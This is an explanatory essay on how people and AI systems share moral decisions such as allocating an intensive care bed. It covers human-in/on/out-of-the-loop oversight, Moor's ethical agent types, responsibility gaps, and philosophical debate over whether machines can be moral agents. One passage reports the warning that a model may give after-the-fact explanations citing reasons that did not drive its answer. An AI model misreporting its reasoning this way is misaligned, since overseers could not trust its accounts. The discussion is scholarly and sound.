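# Humans and machines in moral decisions: who should decide, and who must answer for it

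## What does it mean for people and machines to share a moral decision?

Some decisions can wrong the people they affect, such as which patient to treat first, whether to release a defendant before trial, or whether to fire on a target. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many of these decisions. Some systems offer advice, some carry out a person's choice, and some produce the outcome themselves. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives "bail is denied" and "donor organ will be given to another patient" as examples of what an automated system may output. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors, soldiers and engineers disagree about whether a person must always answer for such a decision, and about how far machines may act without human supervision. They also use the same words for different things, so the terms need clarifying before the arguments begin.

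### The last intensive care bed

Hospitals often have to ration intensive care, and medical criteria do not always settle who should get it. *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) describes a fictional Dr. Goodwill, who runs both the operating schedule and the surgical intensive care unit of her hospital. She arrives one morning to find only one free bed, because a trauma patient took the other overnight. Two cancer patients are waiting for surgery that day. Both will need intensive care afterward, and their medical claims to the bed are about equal.

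Lucille Webster, seventy and frail, has lung cancer after many years of heavy smoking. Her son, a chest surgeon in another state, has cleared a week to be with her. Luis Suarez, fifty-five, has cancer of the esophagus. He speaks little English and had neither insurance nor paid sick leave. When he finally saw a doctor about his pain, the doctor prescribed ulcer medication.

Scully argues for Webster because a cancellation would hurt a frail older woman more, her son's presence will help her recover, and admission to intensive care is the wrong place to repair social injustice. Goldberg argues for Suarez because a delay would be harder on him and his family, and the language barrier makes him more likely to miss a new date. Sade suggests that Dr. Goodwill might reasonably find neither case decisive and flip a coin. Scully also cites the objection that the situation is not a dilemma, since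 staff should judge each patient on his or her own merits. That is a fair warning against ranking people's worth, but staff must still choose between the two patients because there is only one bed.

Whoever loses out here waits a few days, but the stakes are often higher. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article on very old patients, warns that people turned away from a full unit will likely suffer more illness and death.

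### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the hospital buys a program that reads both patients' records and produces a verdict on who should have the bed. The hospital could use it only for advice, so that the screen shows a recommendation with the considerations behind it and nothing happens until Dr. Goodwill assigns the bed. Or the program could assign the bed at six o'clock and give Dr. Goodwill ten minutes to cancel. Or it could assign the bed and notify the surgeons, with nobody able to reverse it. In the last two cases, the program "decides" only in the sense that its output settles the matter unless someone steps in, regardless of what goes on inside it.

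The usual names for these arrangements are human *in the loop*, human *on the loop* and human *out of the loop*. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined them for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command, one with a human on the loop uses force under an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop uses force with no human input. In intensive care today, machines mostly advise. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, found that most approved devices support diagnosis, while others predict dangers such as sepsis. They found research on broad systems that would allocate resources across many patients, but no approved product.

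The labels are inexact. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if the supervision is limited enough. It also quotes the robotic-warfare expert Peter Singer, who says the operator of the C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to override it. That operator and a person who has ten minutes with two medical records both count as "on the loop," though they have very different kinds of veto.

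In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes two further complaints about the terms as the American military uses them, and both also apply to the hospital. First, a person's place depends on which process one considers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car but on the loop of keeping a safe speed and distance. Similarly, a hospital committee that approved the program's ranking rules last spring is in the loop of bed policy, even if nobody is in the loop for this morning's decision. Second, the terms set no minimum standard for the person's contribution. Clicking "accept" without opening either record puts Dr. Goodwill in the loop just as much as studying both for an hour. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to drop the terms. They are still useful for roughly indicating whether anyone can stop a particular decision, but they should be used only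 for that.

Engineers have finer scales. The oldest, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. A surgical robot is highly automated, but it gives the surgeon more precise control over the cut. An implanted defibrillator acts when there is no time for anyone to intervene, so people have to take care beforehand, in design and testing, and afterward, by monitoring the devices in use.

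In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define a machine's autonomy by the role its user plays, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that developers can choose this role separately from the machine's capability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The hospital's program, for example, could have the same code whether it advises Dr. Goodwill or overrules her.

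### Moor's four kinds of machine

The loop terms describe the human's position. Most writers describe the machine's side using a scheme that the philosopher James Moor set out in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and illustrated with examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

Almost any device can be an *ethical-impact agent*, Moor's term for a machine that does people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilot when the ground is too close. In the hospital,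 booking software that cannot put two patients in one bed would be another example. Its designers have already worked out the moral question for it.

An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, applies general principles to it and finds a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor imagined a machine that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to choose whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* likewise makes and justifies moral judgments, but it also has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adults such as Dr. Goodwill are the standard example, and philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

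The bed program would be an explicit ethical agent, or an attempt at one. People have already written rules it could apply. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (2020) offered a staged algorithm for rationing ventilators. It first gives priority to patients with the best chance of surviving and the shortest need for treatment, and it adds criteria such as life expectancy only if ventilators still run short. The first stage would probably rank Webster and Suarez equally. A rule about life expectancy might then favor Suarez, who is fifteen years younger. Yet Scully counts Webster's age in her favor, because it makes a delay more harmful to her. Webster's age can therefore count for or against her depending on the rule, and someone has to choose the rule. Writing the rule down has the advantage of exposing that choice to criticism, but it does not make the choice correct.

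In 2009 Moor still called a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can now identify the moral features of a case and argue for a verdict in ordinary prose. They are obvious candidates for explicit ethical agents, but it is much less clear that they act *from* ethical considerations, as Moor required, rather than merely producing text that accords with them.

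Two more terms distinguish machines by their purpose. An *artificial moral agent* is built to weigh moral considerations and act on the result. An *artificial moral adviser* helps a person reach a moral judgment but leaves the decision to them. The hospital could turn one into the other by changing a setting.

### Who acts, who can be wronged, and who answers

A *moral agent*, without the "artificial," is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A *moral patient*, which need not be a medical patient, is a being that others can wrong. Dr. Goodwill, Webster and Suarez are all both. Webster and Suarez can't act while under anesthetic, but the staff can still wrong them. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Because a being can have one status without the other, a machine's skill at choosing between medical patients is no evidence that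 anyone could wrong the machine. Moor assumed that robots short of full agency would have no rights and that people could repair or reprogram them as needed.

Suppose the bed goes to Webster, Suarez's operation is delayed by a week, and Suarez suffers a complication. People might then make at least three different demands.

His family may want to know who is to blame. This is a question about *responsibility*, which here means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Responsibility is narrower than causation, since the trauma patient helped cause the delay but deserves no blame for it. Moor sensibly thought people could hold a malfunctioning robot causally responsible and then fix it, but fixing a machine is not the same as blaming it. Clinical writers tend to place responsibility with the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, published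 in 2026, holds that physicians remain ethically responsible for final clinical decisions and must critically evaluate the machine's output before acting on it. This is easier to accept when Dr. Goodwill makes the choice herself than when she has ten minutes to cancel the program's choice.

The family may also want an explanation. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. People can be accountable because of the position they hold, as well as because they were at fault. If Dr. Goodwill was asleep while a deputy followed the program's recommendation, she may be blameless but still have to account for what her unit did. Accountability depends heavily on records. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (2026) recommends that staff document why they accepted or declined each patient, including the expected benefit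 and the resources available, so that colleagues from other disciplines can review the reasoning.

The family may also want compensation, which depends on *legal liability*. Freyer and colleagues distinguish two main routes. Product liability applies to manufacturers for the products they put on the market. Fault-based liability can apply to a clinician, hospital or manufacturer whose breach of a duty of care injured the patient, and it depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was. Under the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that significantly modifies a high-risk system can become its legal "provider," which puts it in the manufacturer's position.

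Liability and blame can fall on different people, or on nobody. If Dr. Goodwill picked Webster purely as a favor to a fellow surgeon, and Suarez's operation went perfectly a week later, Suarez would have no injury to sue over, but Dr. Goodwill would still deserve blame. If the program had a defect that no reasonable engineer would have caught, its maker might have to pay damages even though nobody there did anything blameworthy.

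### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: what machines can do, what people should let them do, and who answers for the result.

Capability is largely a matter for experiment, but judging the results still requires a moral standard. In an early test, *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* (2016), nine senior physicians assessed forty cases drawn from real patients. The algorithm's priorities agreed more closely across physicians than the physicians' intuitive priorities did. They also matched reference priorities set by two of the investigators well, with a median kappa of 0.72 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The study shows consistency and agreement with two experts, but it does not establish whether those experts ranked patients justly.

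Newer work on language models raises the same difficulty more sharply. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on cases adapted from studies of kidney allocation. The models largely agreed with people that patients who damage their own health are morally responsible for it, but overwhelmingly did not let that judgment affect who gets the scarce treatment. Such a model would presumably ignore Webster's smoking. That could be a failure of moral reasoning or an improvement on how people reason. Scully thinks Webster should not be penalized for her illness. The experiment can show that the models differ from people, but deciding who is right requires a moral argument.

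A machine's competence to make a decision does not by itself justify letting it decide. Moor pointed out that a person could justifiably prefer to choose their next meal even if a robot were competent to choose it. He also allowed that handing a decision to a machine would be wise if the human decision-makers were biased or incompetent enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review from October 2026, holds that AI systems in intensive care should count as decision support, not as autonomous agents, and notes the lack of definitive evidence that they improve survival. That lack of evidence is a good reason for caution now, but anyone who would still object to a machine assigning beds if the evidence were found would need a different argument.

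Permission to decide does not always require moral capability either. Sade's coin has no moral competence, yet letting it choose between Webster and Suarez is a respectable option because it favors neither of them. Dr. Goodwill, not the coin, answers for the outcome, because she judged the two claims equal and decided to flip. Responsibility is harder to assign when a program weighs the patients' circumstances, because the program seems to take over the judgment for which she would otherwise answer.

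So a hospital that lets the program assign beds must still decide who answers for the assignments. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for harm done by an autonomous weapon (the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot) and found every option unsatisfactory. Philosophers worry that such cases leave a *responsibility gap*, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and moral responsibility* divides responses to such problems into those that reconsider what a moral agent is and those that rethink responsibility itself.

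Having someone to answer for the program's decisions would not settle whether the program should be allowed to make them. The manufacturer could promise to pay for every injury, and Dr. Goodwill could agree to take the blame for every bad assignment, but the hospital would still have to ask whether it owes Luis Suarez a decision made by a person.

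## Can a machine be a full ethical agent?

If only a person can make a moral decision, that could be one reason the hospital owes Luis Suarez a decision by a person. A program that assigned the bed would then affect his life without anyone having judged his claim. Whether only a person can make a moral decision depends on what a moral agent has to be.

Moor's full ethical agent is conscious by definition, so a machine without consciousness can't be one. But the definition doesn't explain why consciousness matters, or settle whether a being without it could still act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame for what it did. Some philosophers think it couldn't, a view that *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) calls the consciousness requirement. They mean *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler agrees that a moral agent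 needs *access* consciousness, which means having information available to its memory and reasoning, so the dispute is over whether it also needs to feel.

Facts about how engineers build today's systems can establish that no present machine is a moral agent. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that no machine could ever be one, which needs an argument that covers every machine anyone might build.

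### Johnson: no intentions, so no agency

The ethicist Deborah Johnson defends the second claim in *Computer systems* (2006). She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause that behavior; the behavior has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

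Johnson thinks computers easily meet the last four conditions. For example, a program's internal state can send a signal that turns off a life support machine, and a patient can die as a result. But Johnson argues that computers lack the intending to act, which comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't, because only John freely formed the intention. Moral agency, on this view, requires intentions that arise from freedom. Since computer systems have no such intentions, Johnson concludes that they "are not and can never be" moral agents on their own.

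Johnson still calls machines moral entities rather than neutral tools, because designers build purposes into them and users carry those purposes out. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war, the mine explodes without anyone operating it, but its designer and the soldiers who laid it are still part of the explanation. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. If its makers can't predict what it will do, they are risking other people's safety.

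Johnson doesn't justify the move from "computers have no such freedom" to "they never will." She considers the reply that some computer systems are nondeterministic, as people supposedly are, and answers that we can't know whether a machine's indeterminism resembles human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that machines are free, but if we can't know either way, we can't know that machines will never be free. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, also points out that we would still call people agents if the laws of nature turned out to fix everything they do, and that adding chance doesn't make anyone more of an agent.

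Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, also conclude that the answer is "never", but without relying on indeterminism. They argue that even a robot with every capacity moral agency requires would lack autonomy, because it is a product of engineering. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele's idea that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to be the way it is. We would probably excuse a man if a hypnotist had secretly implanted his cruel desires, and a robot's values seem to be implanted too.

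That is plausible for a robot whose makers wrote in its values one by one, but less so for a machine that picked up its values through a long learning process whose results nobody chose. People don't choose their genes or their parents either. To rule out every possible machine, the argument needs a difference between engineering and upbringing that holds even for machines that learn their values this way.

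### Floridi and Sanders: morality without minds

Johnson notes that defenders of machine agency can either reject the standard account of moral agency or accept it and show that machines meet it. Floridi and Sanders (2004) reject the standard account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*.

On their view, whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). The hospital's program could meet all three criteria. It reads a new patient's record, reassigns beds at six o'clock without a prompt, and revises its ranking rules as it learns how earlier patients fared.

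On this account, morality is a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The argument is roughly that a moral agent is anything that can perform good or evil actions, and that a system can do this if it meets the three criteria and its actions can cross a moral threshold. Some software meets these conditions, so on this view it is a moral agent, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organizations can qualify in the same way.

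The conclusion follows, but only in a weaker sense of "moral agent" than the earlier debate used. Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of a good or evil act from being responsible for it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that the two can't be separated, because calling someone a moral agent already treats them as a fitting target of praise or blame. She adds that a tornado also operates without human help. A tornado doesn't revise its own rules, so it isn't a counterexample to the three criteria taken together, but it shows that independence from people does little by itself to establish moral agency.

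A hospital could still use the threshold to judge that the program had crossed a line and disconnect it, without first settling whether the program has a mind. Misselhorn defends a middle position of this kind. She thinks some machines are moral agents in a functional sense, because they process morally relevant information and act on the result, but bear no responsibility. Even this functional status depends on people. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent, but a chatbot that offers help in mental crises would stop being one if humanity died out while it kept running, because nobody would be left to interpret its output.

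### Véliz: moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but feels nothing. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She thinks it could not, and that algorithms are in the same position. Her argument has three premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself, respond to moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
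2. Nobody can do these things without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms are not sentient.

Véliz concludes that algorithms are not moral agents. To reach her first premise, she examines eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy" and discards the irrelevant ones. She rejects authenticity, for instance, because a person who merely imitates others is still a moral agent.

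The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. Véliz says the person's aching arms are no *reason* for the robot, which is only following an instruction. It has no desire to relieve the ache and no idea what an ache is like. A human who considers hurting someone may remember pain and flinch. An agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor. But Véliz thinks an agent needs some acquaintance with pain and pleasure, because "entities that do not feel cannot value."

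She conflates this with a second argument, about programming. She says that an algorithm can be programmed but not persuaded, and that one targeting poor people with advertisements for worthless colleges can't decide to find more ethical work. This describes the software that sorted job applicants in 2021 reasonably well, but it is much less accurate for language models, which take in arguments as text and often change their answers in response. Anyone who denies that this is persuasion has to appeal to the model's lack of feeling, since the model does more than follow a fixed instruction.

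Véliz anticipates the objection that a machine which behaved exactly like a moral agent would be one. She first answers that nobody may ever build such a machine, because programs follow proxies for morality. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and adding exceptions would only make the proxy longer. Her second answer, which she considers more important, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about how we describe machines, but it isn't evidence that they aren't moral agents, since a claim can be true even if careless companies benefit from it.

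Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what others think is wrong, yet feel no remorse. She concludes that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. But Semler notes that psychopaths have deficits in rational self-governance as well as in emotion, and that they may simply be *bad* moral agents, who understand the rules and don't care to follow them.

### Semler's four capacities

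Semler takes the other option Johnson described and accepts a demanding standard. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, and she argues that they could succeed. In her view, moral agency requires four core capacities, and each can exist to the degree needed without phenomenal consciousness. She concludes that nobody has shown that a moral agent must be conscious.

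**Action.** A moral agent must act intentionally, which on the usual view takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for Zurich because of it, without any sensation accompanying the belief. She can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. An intention is mostly a plan, and having a plan doesn't have to feel like anything either.

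One might object that Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so their cases show only that a particular belief or desire need not be felt. They don't show that a being that never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. Semler's partial answer is that the leading theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behavior or causal role, and none includes feeling in its definition. Anyone who denies that an unfeeling robot could believe things has to add a requirement to all of these theories.

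**Moral concepts.** Toddlers act, but they aren't moral agents, because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention.

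Pain is the hard case because an unfeeling robot would never know what pain is like. Semler replies that it could know nearly everything else about pain, including that people want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno had compared such a being to a blind woman with a device that identifies light frequencies. He thought she couldn't fully grasp the connection between a color and a mood. Semler thinks this standard is too demanding, because the blind woman has the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why it does.

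**Responsiveness to moral reasons** is a capacity with three parts. If Aleks is choosing between a short way home that would injure a bystander and a longer way that would hurt nobody, he has to notice that the injury matters morally, count it against the short route, and be able to change his choice because of it. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different.

Véliz says that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler agrees that people often do, but denies that they must. People sometimes act on a reason without feeling anything about it, or despite a strong feeling against it. If we learned that someone had made many sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring reasons.

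**Moral understanding.** A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why its rules are right. Semler describes the understanding this person lacks using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, and supply the reasons when told that it is wrong. She can also do the last two in new but similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

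Semler argues that understanding always goes beyond one's own experience, in reply to the many people who will think that a being that has never suffered can't really understand cruelty. Nobody can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we understand why hurting one is wrong. Mel's ordinary sadness doesn't tell her what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does.

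The weakest point in Semler's argument is that every person in her examples has some minimal acquaintance with pleasure and pain, which is all Véliz requires. Mel has been sad, and the people who worry about octopuses have been in pain. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness. She says defenders of the requirement must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt a little pain would help with morality in general.

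That demand is reasonable but hard to meet. By definition, a zombie makes exactly the decisions a conscious person would make, so an agent doesn't need feeling to decide *well*. If feeling matters, it must matter to whether the decision is really the agent's own, or to whether the agent deserves blame for it.

### Motivation and "true" agency

Semler considers two further objections. The first is that nothing would move an unfeeling agent to do the right thing. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that belief alone never motivates. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. People sometimes help because it is right, or for the other person's sake. An unfeeling agent could want others to be well off, and it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Hume can still insist that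 a real desire is a feeling, so the objection depends on the earlier disagreement about desire and adds nothing new.

The second objection is that Semler defines moral agency too weakly, so that a machine can have it. She replies that her robot acts intentionally, on moral considerations it identifies and understands, and that on many theories this is what makes an agent responsible. If only *conscious* intentional actions counted, much of what people do without thinking would not count either.

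But Semler admits that some theories of responsibility give emotions a central place, and that their defenders won't be convinced. This is a large exception. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, treats accountability for one's behavior as part of the concept of moral agency. Véliz thinks that locking up a robot would only look like punishment, because losing freedom punishes only a being that values it. Semler grants that it would be pointless to praise an unfeeling agent to make it happy, but thinks it could still deserve the praise. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a being that could never feel blame can deserve it.

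Semler offers two readings of her conclusion. The bolder one is that the robot would be a moral agent. The more modest one is that she has shifted the burden of proof to those who say it would not be. The modest reading is well supported, but the bolder one needs more argument, because feeling could be necessary even though nobody has explained why.

### Corporations answer for things too

Suppose the hospital itself has wronged Suarez. He can blame it, demand an apology and sue, though nobody thinks a hospital has conscious experiences. Organized groups may therefore be a precedent for responsible machines. List (2021) observes that corporations, courts and states can function as intentional, goal-directed agents, and tentatively suggests that AI systems might qualify as responsible moral agents under similar conditions. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that the responsibility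 of such a group doesn't reduce to that of its members. A company can be to blame for a harm even when its members' shares of the blame are together too small to account for it.

Applied to machines, the argument is that corporations are responsible but not conscious, so a lack of consciousness can't disqualify a machine. The obvious reply is that corporations have conscious members. If the hospital's bed committee treats Suarez unfairly, somebody on it can read his complaint, feel ashamed and change the rule. The bed program has no conscious members who could do this. Semler mentions this reply and avoids resting her case on corporations, although other theorists of group agency, including List and Philip Pettit, regard corporations as moral agents without regarding them as conscious. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) also reject the comparison in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial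 Intelligence Responsibility?*, arguing that corporations and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other.

The reply limits the analogy, but corporations still show that we can hold something responsible even if it isn't itself conscious. They don't settle whether it must contain someone who is conscious, and that question will be harder to avoid with groups that mix people and machines. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing with many artificial engineers, mechanics, managers and inspectors, and warns against assuming that we can hold it responsible as we would a company of humans.

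Suppose the hospital replaced its committee members with programs, one at a time, and kept the same rules and procedures. Either explanation of the committee's responsibility would then be awkward. If the responsibility came from the committee's organization, a committee made up entirely of programs would still be responsible. If it came from the members' consciousness, we would have to say how many conscious members are enough and what they must do.

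Consciousness may matter more to what we owe machines than to what they can be held responsible for. List (2019), in the preprint of *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that phenomenal consciousness might give artificial systems a claim to stronger moral status, but calls the prospect very hypothetical. Semler notes that if only conscious beings can be wronged, her robot would be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that this combination doesn't occur.

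### Keshet: sampling is not choosing

Véliz wrote before chatbots could argue about ethics at length. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes on language models directly, in an argument with four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Such an agent must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
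3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to own their actions.

Keshet concludes that these systems are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. He illustrates the first premise by contrasting a deliberate liar, who can defend or take back the lie, with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. He illustrates the second by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has only malfunctioned, because the number has meaning only for us.

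The title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the bed program runs ten times on the same records and gives the bed to Webster seven times and to Suarez three times. That variation would not be evidence that the program exercised free will. Keshet is right that randomness makes the output vary but does not make anyone its author.

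But this point proves less than the title suggests. The hospital could remove the randomness by having the software always choose the most probable token. The program would then normally give the same output for the same input, but it would be no more or less of an agent than before. So the fourth premise needs other support.

One argument against full ethical agency is based on how models are trained. Keshet says that models learn to predict the next token of human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and developers adjust it according to a reward. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) describes this kind of reward-based training as a common part of how language models are made. Rewards don't give a model commitments, but an argument based on training should account for reinforcement learning too.

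Keshet also answers functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This argument works against someone who cares only about behavior, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They can still ask what "meaningful to the system" adds once all the internal roles are in place.

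Finally, Keshet says that in one conversation a model may produce a firm claim that promises are binding, and in another a justification for breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, so the important claim is that the model can't reconcile its answers. Anyone can test this by showing a model both answers and asking it to reconcile them. If it does so well, Keshet can still deny that the model is bound by its answers, but he will need a reason other than the inconsistency.

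Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers such a reason. Fenoglio reviews experiments in which models described tendencies that researchers had trained into them, partly recognized their own earlier text, and sometimes, though unreliably, detected concepts injected into their internal activity. This looks like a little of the self-reference that Keshet says is missing, but Fenoglio thinks it is irrelevant. For Fenoglio, making a commitment means holding a position in a social practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences, and no behavior, however sophisticated, could show that a system holds such a position.

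This explains why a chatbot's promise seems empty. It also makes "cannot" a strange word, since people could in principle grant a machine a position in a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

### What good moral reasoning shows

Suppose a model reads both patients' records, weighs Webster's frailty against Suarez's language barrier, and defends its verdict better than most doctors would. It has passed a functional test. Brophy proposes ten criteria for such tests, including agreement with widely shared moral principles, sensitivity to context, openness to correction and moral imagination. Brophy assumes from the start that language models don't have moral agency, and the criteria are for *simulating* it. A hospital needs a functional test to know whether it can rely on the model's verdicts.

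Behavior can also be evidence against philosophical claims about what machines can't do. A model with Semler's third capacity, when told that Webster's son can no longer come or that Suarez speaks fluent English, should change its ranking if and only if the new fact matters. If a model handled hundreds of such changes well, it would be hard to maintain that it can't respond to moral reasons in any sense.

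The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. Brophy warns that a model may construct its explanation after the fact, using reasons that had no part in producing the answer. The explanation might cite the language barrier as the reason for choosing Suarez when the model had responded to his age. To find out which facts affected the answer, researchers would have to vary them one by one, and preferably look inside the model as well.

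None of this shows whether a machine is conscious. The moral zombie behaves exactly like a conscious person, so good behavior can't distinguish the two. Language models, moreover, learned from text written by people who have feelings and often describe them, so a model would probably write convincingly about remorse whether or not it felt any. An inability to discuss ethics doesn't show a lack of feeling either, since newborns can't discuss ethics and nobody concludes that they feel nothing.

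### Not yet, or never?

The positions differ less about present machines than about possible ones.

| | Is any present machine a moral agent? | Could a future machine be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | No | No, because computer systems have no free intentions |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No | No, because engineering deprives a robot of autonomy |
| Véliz | No | Perhaps, if it could feel |
| Keshet | No language model is | The argument covers only systems that work like language models |
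| Fenoglio | No | Open, depending on institutions |
| Semler | No | Yes in principle, even without consciousness |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, but without responsibility | Yes, but without responsibility |

The argument that machines can never be full ethical agents is weak. Johnson bases it on a kind of freedom, but she also says we can't tell whether machines have it. Hakli and Mäkelä's version works only if engineering differs sharply from upbringing. There is a stronger case that no machine is a full ethical agent yet, partly because Véliz and Semler both accept this despite disagreeing about consciousness. Véliz says no present machine qualifies because none of them feels. Semler thinks feeling is unnecessary but that machines are still far from qualifying, since simple chatbots don't qualify and the four capacities will be hard to build.

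Semler's verdict depends on what machines can do, so better machines could overturn it, and language models have already made parts of it less obvious. Improvements in moral reasoning would not overturn Véliz's verdict, because it depends on whether machines can feel. She thinks a machine might need something like a living body to feel anything, and she puts the burden of proof on whoever says that it does.

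## Should some moral decisions be kept for humans even if machines decide well?

Hospitals will have to choose which programs to buy long before anyone settles whether a machine can feel. A hospital that wants Dr. Goodwill to keep the bed decision could defend this in two ways. It could argue that there is no good reason to build artificial moral agents. Or it could accept that a program might weigh the claims of Webster and Suarez as well as any doctor, but argue that a person should decide anyway.

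### Do machines need morals, or only safety?

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) is the best-known attempt to show that nobody needs artificial moral agents. It collects and rejects six reasons that machine ethicists (researchers who try to build ethical behavior into machines) have given for making them. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) defends those reasons one by one. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators reply separately and often disagree with each other.

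Machine ethicists often say that artificial moral agents are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies, where they can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog could injure someone in a care home, so trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech associated with heart attacks. Lives depend on these calls, yet the human operator still decides what to do.

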